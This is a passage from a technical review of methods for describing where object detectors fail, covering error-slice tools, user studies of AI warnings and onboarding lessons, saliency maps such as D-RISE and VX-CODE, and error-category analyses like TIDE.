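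Chen and colleagues tried to predict failures beyond their test images in two ways. They either asked GPT to guess weak combinations of tags or took a combination already known to be weak and swapped one tag for a similar one. For detection, performance was 18% below normal on GPT's guesses and 65% below normal on the swapped combinations. GPT's guesses worked better for image classification, where performance was 18% below normal on them and 8% below normal on the swapped combinations. Swapping tags can only find weaknesses similar to those already known.

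Testing a sentence also requires enough examples. GH-ESD's result for cars almost completely hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical tests can miss rare failures and that the list of proposed sentences may never be complete. They have built an interactive version in which a person can add suspected failures. Someone who has watched the detector might well suggest a failure that the model would not propose and the test images do not show, but the program can test it only if somebody also supplies images of it.

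### Retraining a detector with the sentences

If a sentence describes a real weakness, retraining on images that fit it should help. Zhang and colleagues scored the bicycles in COCO's training images against the sentence about bicycles hidden by people. They then retrained the detector Faster R-CNN on the 3,252 images that contained bicycles, once treating all the images alike and once using GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. The sentence helped define the groups.

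| Version | Average precision for bicycles | Average recall for bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary retraining | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Retraining guided by the sentence | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The guided version scored five points higher than ordinary retraining, but the supplement shows that it also had a learning rate five times as high. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, so the higher rate could account for some or all of the difference.

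The weights can also barely adapt under the printed settings. At 16 images per step, ten passes through the images take about 2,030 steps. After each step, the program multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.00001 × loss), where the loss measures how badly the model is doing on that group. Even if one group's loss stayed one unit above another's throughout, its weight would end only about 2% higher. The sentence could still have helped, because all groups start with equal weight, so a small group of hidden bicycles counts as much as a large group of visible ones. But Zhang and colleagues report results for bicycles as a whole, which do not show whether the hidden ones improved.

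HiBug2's retraining test has a better control. Chen and colleagues tagged a pool of new images, picked 500 that matched the worst groups, and retrained a detector on them. Its mean average precision on a separate test set rose from 0.651 to 0.683, averaged over five runs. It rose to only 0.655 with 500 images chosen at random, and to 0.673 with images chosen by the older HiBug. This is good evidence that descriptions of failures can guide the choice of training images, as Alvey and colleagues hoped when they proposed their closed loop. But Chen and colleagues did not compare their choice with picking the images on which the detector was least confident, which would require no descriptions, so the test doesn't show that descriptions are the best guide.

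## Experiments with people who are told where a model fails

A true sentence about a detector's failures can help an engineer choose training images without helping an operator decide when to overrule the detector. Nobody has tested whether the drone sentences help operators, since both of their intended users were hypothetical. But researchers have tried similar sentences on people judging hotel reviews, identifying birds, or looking for traffic lights with help from a real detector. People who were told about the AI's weaknesses often did a little better than people who had only its answers, though in most comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

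### Warnings next to the item

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether a short statement about accuracy helps people decide when to overrule an AI. They recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each of them 30 items to classify. A third of the workers had no help. Another third saw an AI's answer to each item, and the rest saw the AI's answers plus a warning on the ten items that belonged to groups where the AI was weak. Each worker did one of three tasks:

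- *Hotel reviews*: decide whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. The AI was weak on reviews of fewer than 50 words and on those with more than three exclamation marks.
- *Satellite images*: choose one of ten categories. The AI was weak on clouds and glaciers, and on meadows and golf courses.
- *Birds*: choose one of ten species. The AI was weak on two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

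All three are classification tasks that don't require anyone to find an object in a picture, so the study can't show how people cope when a detector misses a person and displays nothing.

The AI was a mock-up. The researchers fixed its answers so that every participant saw the same number of errors:

| Items | Number | Correct AI answers | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group (no warning) | 20 | 19 | 95% |
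| First weak group | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All items | 30 | 22 | 73.3% |

However, the researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that it was 90% accurate, which was higher than its true accuracy. They wanted to imitate a good system with a few weak spots, and a test with a true accuracy of 90% would have taken too long. They argue that the false figure doesn't affect their comparisons because it was the same with and without warnings. But the warnings partly corrected the figure, since people who were warned on a third of the items that the AI was usually wrong could work out that 90% was too high, while people without warnings had to notice this on their own. Some of the benefit of the warnings could therefore come from correcting the false figure, and users who already knew the true accuracy would not get that part.

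Each warning was a sentence, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", shown next to the item it applied to. Unlike an operator who had read about a detector's weaknesses in a manual, participants did not have to remember a warning or recognise the situations it covered.

### Better than no AI, but not clearly better than the AI alone

Cabrera and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or scored below 10%, which left about 23 people for each combination of task and condition.

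| Task | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI | Compared with AI but no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | about 14 points higher (95% interval 6 to 22) | no significant difference |
| Satellite images | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Birds | about 8 points higher (95% interval 0 to 16) | no significant difference |

People judging reviews were right 56% of the time without help and about 70% of the time with warnings, a gain of 14 points. Those with warnings would have scored 73% by accepting all the AI's answers. In the bird task, people with warnings did better on average than either the AI or people working alone, but the gain over working alone was only just significant (p = 0.048). The satellite task left little room for improvement, because people were right about 90% of the time without help.

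The last column, which is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to add warnings to a system already in use, shows no significant benefit in any task. Warnings may still help. The overall differences have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a study of this size would probably have missed a real benefit of 5 points.

The participants also had no special knowledge of the tasks, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. Cabrera and colleagues point out that a radiologist looking for tumours might respond to warnings differently.

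### Overruling the AI, and relying on it elsewhere

Cabrera and colleagues expected warnings to help people overrule the AI where it was weak. This happened clearly in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted wrong answers about birds they could have told apart themselves. People who also saw the warnings did about as well as those with no AI.

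The review task shows that people may not act on a warning even when it gives them enough information to correct the AI. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of the reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right for 80% of them. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. But people with warnings did not do significantly better than the others on either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. An instruction such as "the other answer is usually right" might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

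The warnings also seemed to make people rely more on the AI where there was no warning, which the researchers had not expected. On the 20 main reviews, people with the AI's answers were about 14 points more accurate than people without them, and those who also had warnings were about 21 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. They call the added reliance the more consistent of the two effects, but the evidence for it is weak. Among people with the AI's answers, those with and without warnings differed by about 7 points on the main reviews and 1 point on the main satellite images, and the researchers report no significant difference in any task.

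Relying more on the AI in cases without a warning is also safe only if the warnings cover all its serious weaknesses. They did in this experiment, because the researchers had put almost all the errors into the two groups with warnings. A real list of a detector's failures is likely to be incomplete. In the tests described earlier, Domino found only 36% of the weaknesses that its developers had planted. An operator who trusts a detector more because it comes with warnings will also trust it more where it fails without one.

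People with and without warnings gave similar, mostly favourable answers when asked how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again. This suggests that suppliers may be able to admit an AI's weaknesses without putting customers off, but fewer than 50 people answered in each task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People given warnings also improved during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per item for reviews and 0.3 for birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points from the first item to the last. This could mean warnings help people learn when to overrule an AI. But Cabrera and colleagues looked for the trend only after seeing the data, and they do not report testing whether people given warnings improved faster than the others.

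### Actionable, simple and significant

Cabrera and colleagues wrote the warnings to follow their three rules for a useful description, which should be *actionable* (helping people decide whether and how to overrule the AI), *simple*, and *significant* (about a common or serious failure). The simplicity rule draws partly on work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people shown more details about a model were worse at spotting its errors.

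It also draws on *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 study by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues about an AI's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. According to Cabrera and colleagues, the study found that people work best with an AI whose error boundary is simple and predictable. A detector that never finds people seen from directly overhead would have such a boundary. One that finds 30% of them would be just as simple to describe but less predictable, because the operator can't tell which people it will find. A buyer might therefore do better with a slightly less accurate detector whose failures are easier to describe.

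The experiment did not test the rules, because all the warnings were meant to follow them. It did not compare these warnings with long ones or with warnings about trivial failures. The results for reviews do suggest that a warning can be short and accurate without being actionable.

### Lessons about a traffic-light detector

A study with a real detector found a clearer benefit from teaching people about its weaknesses in advance. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. Participants could see the answer, box and confidence score from a detector, Faster R-CNN. They only had to answer yes or no for the whole image, which is easier than checking every box.

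Mozannar and colleagues chose what the lessons would teach by comparing the detector with people, since people may do even worse where the detector is weak. Suppose a detector is right on 78% of all images but only 62% of night images, and people on their own are right on 55% of night images. An ordinary list of failures would include night images, but telling people to ignore the detector on those images would reduce their accuracy.

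Their program, IntegrAI, therefore looks for groups of images where people would do better if they changed how they used the detector. Twenty-five people first judged images with and without its help. For each group of similar images, the program then calculates

gain = errors with people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule

where the rule is either "use the detector's answer" or "ignore it". If people now make 30 errors on a group of 100 images and would make 18 by always using the detector's answer, the gain is 12. The program keeps groups with a large enough gain, and for this study it found ten.

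To describe a group, IntegrAI gives a language model the captions of 15 images from the group and 5 from outside it. It then finds the outside image that fits the description best and the inside image that fits it worst, adds their captions, and has the model improve the description. In one example, the group consisted of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic because captions don't mention cars unless they are present. After the program added the caption of a busy city street at night, the model began to contrast the group with busy streets, and after another round it described the highway as "uncongested".

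Each lesson began with one image from a group. The participant judged it and learned whether they and the detector had been right. They then saw the description of the group, the recommended rule, and how accurate the detector and people were on such images. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had answered wrongly.

All participants, including those who had no lessons, first read a card that gave the detector's overall accuracy and its accuracy on six kinds of image. The experiment therefore measured only what the lessons added to the card. Parts of the card were of little use. It gave an accuracy of 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but anyone who knew how many lights an image contained would not need the detector. A performance statement can help an operator only if they can tell whether it applies to an image without already knowing the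 correct answer.

Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images per condition. The p-values below compare each result with that of people who had the detector but no lessons, after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% | 0.27 |
| People alone | 78.5% | 0.46 |
| People with the detector | 77.2% | – |
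| With the detector and lessons | 82.6% | 0.04 |
| With the detector, lessons and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 0.27 |
| With the detector and on-screen recommendations | 81.4% | 0.21 |
| With the detector and practice, but no descriptions | 80.4% | 0.26 |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per 20 images. People who had taken the lessons were 3.6 points more accurate than the detector alone. Mozannar and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, but it is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

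It is less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. The people in the last row judged practice images and learned the right answers, but saw no descriptions. Their accuracy did not rise significantly, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone does not explain the gain from the lessons. But the lessons beat practice by only 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The practice images also came from groups found by Domino, not IntegrAI, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether the descriptions or the choice of images mattered.

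Repeating the advice on the screen did not seem to help. The same people who took the lessons judged some images with recommendations and some without, in random order. With the recommendations, they were less accurate and took 7.6 seconds per image instead of 5.9. They also pressed the button to use the detector's answer on 66.5% of images, if that surprisingly high figure is right, compared with 25.5% without the recommendations. Cabrera and colleagues' warnings also appeared on the screen, but without any earlier lessons, and they seemed to help with the woodpeckers. No study has tested the same sentences in both advance training and on-screen warnings, so the better time to show them is still unknown.

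Lessons made no difference in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. People working alone answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% with GPT-3.5 and 74% with GPT-3.5 and lessons. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than most participants, so they had little to gain from ignoring it. Its explanations also often included expressions of doubt, which already gave people a reason to check the answer. A warning seems most likely to help when the person can do better than the AI on the cases the warning covers and has no other sign that something is wrong.

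### When people write the descriptions themselves

Warnings have to be written correctly before people can learn from them. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked participants to identify and describe the groups where the AI was weak. Only half did so correctly, and they used the AI significantly better than the rest. This may partly be because people who are good at spotting patterns are also good at the task.

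Many methods for finding error slices also rely on a developer to describe what the images in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are true in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, who each wrote 12 descriptions. They call the model an object detection model, but it was a classifier that named the objects in a whole image without drawing boxes.

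The students saw 20 images at a time, with a red border around each one where the model had missed an object such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Some sets came from Domino, some came from a method called PlaneSpot, and some consisted of random errors. The students wrote one description for each set, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that fitted it.

To check each description, Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to search for other images that fitted it, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on a sample of typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

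About half of those descriptions were correct. The students did best with Domino's images, but the exact figures depended heavily on how Johnson and colleagues did the check:

| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Comparison with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Different way of searching for matches | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

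Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant with all three methods and PlaneSpot's with none, even though PlaneSpot uses the model's internal activity and Domino needs only inputs and outputs. But these tests treated every description as separate evidence, although each student had written several. With only 15 students and five kinds of object, the results are less certain than the number of descriptions suggests.

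A description could fit the images a student saw and still be wrong. When at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of images from these programs. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs look for errors and may pick out the worst images of a group. Suppose a model finds 80% of all giraffes, and also 80 of the 100 giraffes standing near trees. A program could group 18 of the 20 giraffes near trees that the model missed with two that it found. All 20 images would fit "giraffes near trees", and the model's accuracy on them would be 10%, even though it is no more likely to miss giraffes near trees than other giraffes.

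The students also often disagreed. Three students described each set of images, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions. A team could test each description, but a developer working alone would have only one and might not realise there were others.

Some descriptions were also too vague to check. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", where someone would have to decide what counts as far. The membership functions in the drone study avoid this problem by defining each word numerically. Several students asked to see more than the 20 images on display, and one wanted to search for others to test their description.

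### Six engineers with an interactive tool

VISLIX (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that lets developers search for other failures in this way. The models it examines are real object detectors, unlike the one in the students' experiment. It groups a detector's false alarms and misses using crops of the object and its surroundings. A vision-language model answers questions about each error, and a language model generates follow-up questions, then writes an explanation of the error and a summary for the whole group. Unlike performance statements, the summaries also include possible reasons why the detector failed.

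Yan and colleagues tried VISLIX with six researchers and engineers who worked on driver assistance and automated driving, with about seven years' experience on average. After a ten-minute tutorial, each spent half an hour looking for weaknesses in two detectors while thinking aloud. Three examined detectors for cars and people, and the other three examined detectors for dogs and chairs.

In the car detector's results, the experts found a group of errors in images of airports. According to VISLIX, the detector had mistaken trucks and aeroplanes for cars and had missed cars behind trucks or luggage carts. The experts agreed but suggested other causes too. One noticed that some of the "false alarms" were real cars that the labellers had overlooked. An engineer who relied only on the explanation might have collected more airport images without correcting the labels. In the person detector's results,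 the same expert noticed many errors in images of people with horses. VISLIX had not grouped these errors, so the expert selected them on the screen and saved them as a new group.

Another expert suspected that snow caused problems for the car detector, searched for cars in snow, and created a group with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. The expert concluded that snow-covered cars and poor visibility could affect the detector. The group contained 5 false alarms and 8 misses, which together with the precision and recall imply only 3 correct detections. Because the detector found 3 of 11 cars, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 0.10 to 0.57, well below the detector's overall recall of 0.78.

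But the sample was biased. The search covers only the detector's errors, and VISLIX then adds correct detections that look very similar to them. A car in snow that the detector found easily might never enter the group. This resembles the problem with the giraffes. To find out whether snow matters, the expert would have needed all the images with snow, including those where the detector did well.

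The experts found VISLIX easy to use and liked being able to test their own ideas. Two said that the explanations could be superficial and might not give the specific reason for a failure. Some explanations were also wrong. In one group, VISLIX's explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had put boxes around only part of a dog or that the towels and pillows had hidden some of it. The explanations of the individual errors were mostly sound, and the mistake seems to have arisen when the language model summarised them. GPT-4 had similarly introduced mistakes when it condensed the drone sentences. VISLIX's explanations could miss small size as a cause of failure, because its models often failed to detect how little of the image a very small box covered. Size was one of the strongest influences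 on missed objects in the tests on real driving images.

Yan and colleagues also retrained the person detector for one more round on images similar to those in eight groups that the experts had saved. Its mean average precision rose from 75.4% to about 78.5% when they chose the images using VISLIX's descriptions, and slightly more, to 78.8%, when they chose them by visual similarity alone. An extra round on the original training images lowered it to 72.7%. The experts' choice of groups may well have helped, but the descriptions were not necessary for the improvement.

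A study with six experts is a good way to find problems with a tool. If a fault bothers 30% of users, there is an 88% chance that at least one of six will encounter it. These experts asked for practical changes such as zooming and a separate display of the correct answers. The study is much less informative about how many engineers would benefit. Even if all six had found VISLIX useful, the true share among similar engineers could be as low as 54%. The experts' agreement with an explanation is also weak evidence that it is true, because the students' descriptions often seemed to fit the images and were still wrong. Because all six used VISLIX, the study can't show whether they found more real weaknesses than they would have by looking through the detector's errors without the tool.

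## Comparison with heat maps, error categories and other explanations

Suppose a drone hovers 8 metres above a hiker, almost directly overhead, and its person detector misses the hiker. In earlier tests (the figures are invented), the detector found 12 of 40 people seen close up from this angle and 90% of everyone else. A performance statement would be "among people seen close up from nearly overhead, the detector finds 30%, against 90% elsewhere". This shows that the miss fits a known weakness, but doesn't explain why the detector missed this hiker and found twelve other people under the same conditions. Other techniques that might help are heat maps, error categories, checks of the detector's components, and written explanations of single predictions.

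### Heat maps from random masks

A *saliency map* is a heat map of the image regions that most affected one prediction. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which makes these maps by hiding random parts of an image thousands of times and recording how the detector's output changes. To investigate the missed hiker, the developer would draw the correct box by hand, and the program would then take five steps:

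1. It stores the hand-drawn box as the target, with the label "person" and an *objectness* of 1. Objectness is an estimate, which some detectors produce, of the probability that a box contains an object of any kind.
2. It makes the masks, usually 5,000 of them. Each starts as a grid of 16 × 16 cells, and the program keeps or hides each cell with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to cover the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and shifts it by a random amount.
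3. It runs the detector on every masked image and collects the candidate boxes.
4. It compares each candidate with the target and uses the highest similarity as the weight of that mask.
5. It multiplies each mask by its weight and adds up the results.

The similarity has three factors:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Class similarity compares the two sets of class probabilities, and is 1 if the candidate puts all its probability on "person". Because the score is the product of the factors, a candidate in the right place with the wrong label still scores low. The program leaves out the objectness factor for detectors that don't produce an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN.

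Here are four masks for the hiker, with invented values:

| Mask | Hiker's body | Hiker's shadow | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | visible | hidden | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 3 | hidden | visible | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The value is 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27 for the body and 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32 for the shadow, so the map would be slightly hotter over the shadow. The developer might guess that the detector recognizes people mostly by their outline from the side, and that only the shadow has that outline in this picture. A program that writes performance statements could not have led the developer to this guess unless its table of conditions had a column for shadows.

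Petsiuk and colleagues call D-RISE a black-box method because it doesn't use the detector's weights or gradients. But it does use the candidate boxes, each with a probability for every class, before the detector discards those that are duplicates or have low confidence. A commercial product may return only its final boxes, and for a missed hiker there would often be no box to compare with the target. D-RISE is also slow, taking about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN with 5,000 masks, though one set of runs covers every object in the image.

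### What D-RISE maps have shown

Petsiuk and colleagues made a map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They infer that the detector recognised parts of the backpack but probably discarded it at a later step, such as the removal of duplicate boxes. They suggest that if a map highlights nothing relevant, the detector has not learned the necessary features. The hiker's developer would need new training images if the detector had not learned the features, but perhaps only a change of settings if it had discarded the object later. The two cases can be hard to tell apart by eye, because software that stretches the colours to fill the scale can make a region with a value of 0.02 on one map look as hot as a region with 0.3 on another.

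The quality of the maps was measured with three scores. The *pointing game* checks whether the hottest point lies inside the object's outline. *Deletion* removes pixels from the image, hottest first, and measures how quickly the output departs from the original detection. A faster departure gives a lower score, which is better. *Insertion* adds the hottest pixels to an empty image, and a higher score is better.

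| Method | Hottest point inside the object | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE has the best score on all three metrics, but the other two methods were designed for classifiers, and its lead over Gradient on deletion is tiny. A map can also score well in the pointing game by staying on the object even if the detector relies on the surroundings, as when it used ski poles to find skis. All the scores come from objects that YOLOv3 reported, so they don't measure how well D-RISE explains a miss.

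Earlier research had found that some popular heat-map methods produce almost the same map for a model with random weights as for the trained model. D-RISE passed this check, since its maps became unintelligible when the weights were random. Petsiuk and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 detector with a deliberate fault, by placing a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images. When they put the dot on plain background, the detector reported a hydrant, and the map highlighted the dot. In another picture, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle. The article's text attributes this mistake to the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top, but the caption attributes it to the dot. Apparently even people who know the fault can interpret the same map in two ways.

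### Separate maps for the label and the edges of the box

D-RISE combines label and position in one score, so its map can't show which of the two a region affected. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit that makes five maps for each detection, one for the label and one for each edge of the box. The toolkit needs access to the inside of the network because it uses *gradients*, which measure how much an output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If the detector had drawn a box around only the hiker's head, the map for the bottom edge might help explain why the box ended there.

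When the detector draws no box around a hiker, the miss is harder to explain this way. Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient methods can't explain missed objects because there is no output to start from. This seems too strong, since Padmanabhan and colleagues made maps for a partly trained detector that reported nothing. They started from the internal candidate that became the detection after full training. A developer with access to the network could try the same with the candidate nearest to the hiker.

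Gradient-based heat maps do not always reliably show what a detector has learned. In images of marine debris, the highlighted pixels gathered around a chain as training progressed, but the maps for a small hook changed much less between the untrained and trained network. None of the four gradient methods was clearly best at explaining both labels and boxes for all three detectors in the study.

A viewer can also read too much into a heat map. When the detector EfficientDet mistook a dog for a cat, Padmanabhan and colleagues wrote that it was "imagining a long tail". The map highlights parts of the dog and a striped background along the edge of its body. The tail is their interpretation, which they could have tested by changing the background and running the detector again.

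### Regions that matter only together

An image region can have little effect on a detection by itself but a large effect in combination with another region. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) introduces VX-CODE, a method for finding these combinations. It starts with an empty image and adds small patches, one, two or three at a time. At each step it chooses the patches that, together with those already in place, bring the detector's output closest to the original detection. A second version starts with the full image and removes patches.

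They measure a joint effect by the *interaction*, which for two patches is the effect of both together minus the effect of each alone. Suppose an empty image has a similarity of 0 to the target, the hiker's body alone gives 0.2, the shadow alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.8. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. If each patch alone gave 0.5 and both together also gave 0.5, the interaction would be −0.5, and adding the second patch would not increase the similarity.

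Yamauchi and colleagues also trained a detector on images with a planted marker, this time beside the objects in 70% of the images. For an aeroplane, D-RISE highlighted only the marker, while VX-CODE highlighted the marker and the aeroplane. The detector used both. VX-CODE also linked two ordinary errors to the objects' surroundings: a dog labelled as a bird to the large area of sky in the picture, and a badly placed box around a bicycle to the person on it.

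VX-CODE's best insertion scores were 0.74 on 200 wrong labels and 0.79 on 200 badly placed boxes from a detector called DETR, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for D-RISE. However, VX-CODE chooses its patches to maximise the same similarity that the insertion score measures, so it has a built-in advantage. The comparison included no missed objects, so it doesn't show how well VX-CODE would explain them. VX-CODE could presumably start from a hand-drawn box in those cases, as D-RISE does.

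### Asking people about heat maps

A heat map is useful to a drone operator only if it helps them predict what the detector will do with the next image. Petsiuk et al. and Padmanabhan et al. both ran user studies, but they asked participants which maps they preferred rather than testing whether the maps helped them make such predictions.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE maps from YOLOv3 with maps from a smaller and much less accurate version. They used 242 objects that both detectors had found and collected five answers for each from a pool of 32 online workers. The workers judged YOLOv3's map better in 50.2% of the answers and the weaker detector's map better in 27.4%. The maps therefore contain some information about which detector is better. But the workers did not have to predict or notice errors, and they may have preferred maps that covered the object neatly.

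The 52 people in Padmanabhan and colleagues' study compared maps from the four gradient methods and generally preferred the two that average over slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. They also chose between four ways of showing the maps for all objects in one picture. A version with polygons around the important pixels received 89 of the 156 votes, or 57%. (The article calls these "89 users", but each of the 52 people voted three times.) In 18 answers, people found none of the four versions understandable, mostly for pictures with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones, which a drone above a crowd would often produce.

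A more useful experiment would give one group heat maps from a detector and another group performance statements about it, then ask both to predict which people the detector will miss in new images. A third group would make the same predictions with only the average score, to show whether either explanation helps. A second test could use the detector with the planted dot. Petsiuk and colleagues knew where the dot was before they looked at the maps, but participants in this test would not know about it and would have to find out what is wrong.

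Neither their study nor Padmanabhan and colleagues' included performance statements, and the experiments with warnings and lessons had no heat-map group. So we can't tell from these results which kind of explanation helps people more.

### Sorting the errors into categories

Error categories describe what kind of mistake the detector made. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29 tools for diagnosing models from their outputs. They trace the approach for detectors to a 2009 study by Dollár and colleagues, which reported results for pedestrians by size, shape and occlusion. Hoiem and colleagues made the approach systematic in 2012 by labelling each object with properties such as size, viewpoint and visible parts, and measuring average precision separately for each value. Their charts contain the same kind of information as a performance statement, so a program could turn a bar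 for small objects directly into a sentence.

Hoiem and colleagues also sorted false alarms by their apparent cause, such as a badly placed box or confusion with a similar class. TIDE later extended the categories to missed objects and would count the hiker as an outright miss.

For many missed objects, the developer learns from the error category only that no wrong label or badly placed box explains the miss. When Miller and colleagues applied TIDE to two detectors on COCO, these outright misses made up 47% of all missed objects for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet. The categories also don't describe when the errors happen, which is what the operator needs to know.

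Error categories become more useful when combined with conditions. The invented detector missed 28 of the 40 people seen close up from nearly overhead. If 20 of those 28 had no box and 8 had a badly placed one, an operator who checks every box would catch the 8 but overlook the 20. According to Fraternali and colleagues, eight of the 29 tools offer both error categories and properties of the input.

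### Finding the component that failed

Miller and colleagues went further and traced each miss to a step inside the detector. A detector of the kind they studied first proposes regions that might contain an object. It then adjusts the boxes, gives each one a label or dismisses it as background, and finally removes duplicates. Their program asks the following questions about a missed object:

1. Did any adjusted box overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5? If not, the program checks the original proposals. Either one of them fitted and the adjustment spoiled it, or no proposal fitted in the first place.
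2. Did any of the well-placed boxes have the right label with a confidence of at least 0.3? If so, the detector had found the object and then discarded the box as a duplicate of a more confident one.
3. If not, did any of those boxes have a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.3? If so, the detector confused the object with another class. Otherwise, it took the object for background.

On COCO, the two detectors lost objects at these steps:

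| Reason for the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment spoiled a good box | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The detector took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The detector chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| The detector discarded the right box as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Miller and colleagues found that most of the errors TIDE reports as badly placed boxes came from the labelling step, so an engineer who relies on TIDE's category might mistakenly work on the step that adjusts boxes. In one example, the detector had a well-placed box but discarded it because a badly placed one had a higher confidence. Discarded duplicates account for only about 7% of misses in these two detectors, which makes Petsiuk and colleagues' suggestion about the backpack less likely. Highlighted straps would also fit a detector that found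 some evidence of a backpack but assigned background a higher probability.

The hiker's detector most likely took the hiker for background too, because that is the usual reason for a miss. A drone's detector that knows only "person" cannot confuse a person with another class, so if it was trained on too few images from steep angles, it would take more people for background. Detectors that could choose between 80 classes failed differently on pictures of books, bottles and cups that people had turned to unusual angles in front of a robot. Confusion with another class became the main reason for misses, and its share rose by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues suspect a lack of training images from those angles.

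Miller and colleagues also propose a live warning. Whenever Faster R-CNN mistook an object for background, its proposal step had found the right region, so a strong proposal with no final box might indicate a miss. This warning could alert the operator to the hiker in this image, which a list of weak conditions can't do. However, their definition partly guarantees that the proposal step found the right region, because they count a miss as "mistaken for background" only if a box had fitted the object. Faster R-CNN also makes 1,000 proposals per image, so the operator would face constant false alarms unless the program could distinguish the few missed objects from the many proposals that contain none.

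Tracing misses in this way requires every internal box and score, which a buyer of a closed product doesn't have. The questions also follow the steps of one family of detectors, and Miller and colleagues leave other designs, including transformer-based ones, to future work.

### Sentences about a single prediction

A sentence such as "the detector missed the hiker because only the head and shoulders were visible" resembles a performance statement, but it gives a reason for one result, and counting results can't confirm it. Methods that generate such sentences mostly explain image classifiers, so a developer would have to adapt them to explain why a detector missed the hiker.

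Critics say these methods give reasons that sound right but don't reflect how the model made its decision. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, point out that most earlier systems learned from explanations written by people, and therefore repeat what people would say. Their results support this criticism. When they used CLIP to score how well each system's sentences fitted the images, one earlier system scored exactly 28.53 for all five classifiers in their main comparison, presumably because it wrote the same sentences whichever classifier it was supposed to explain.

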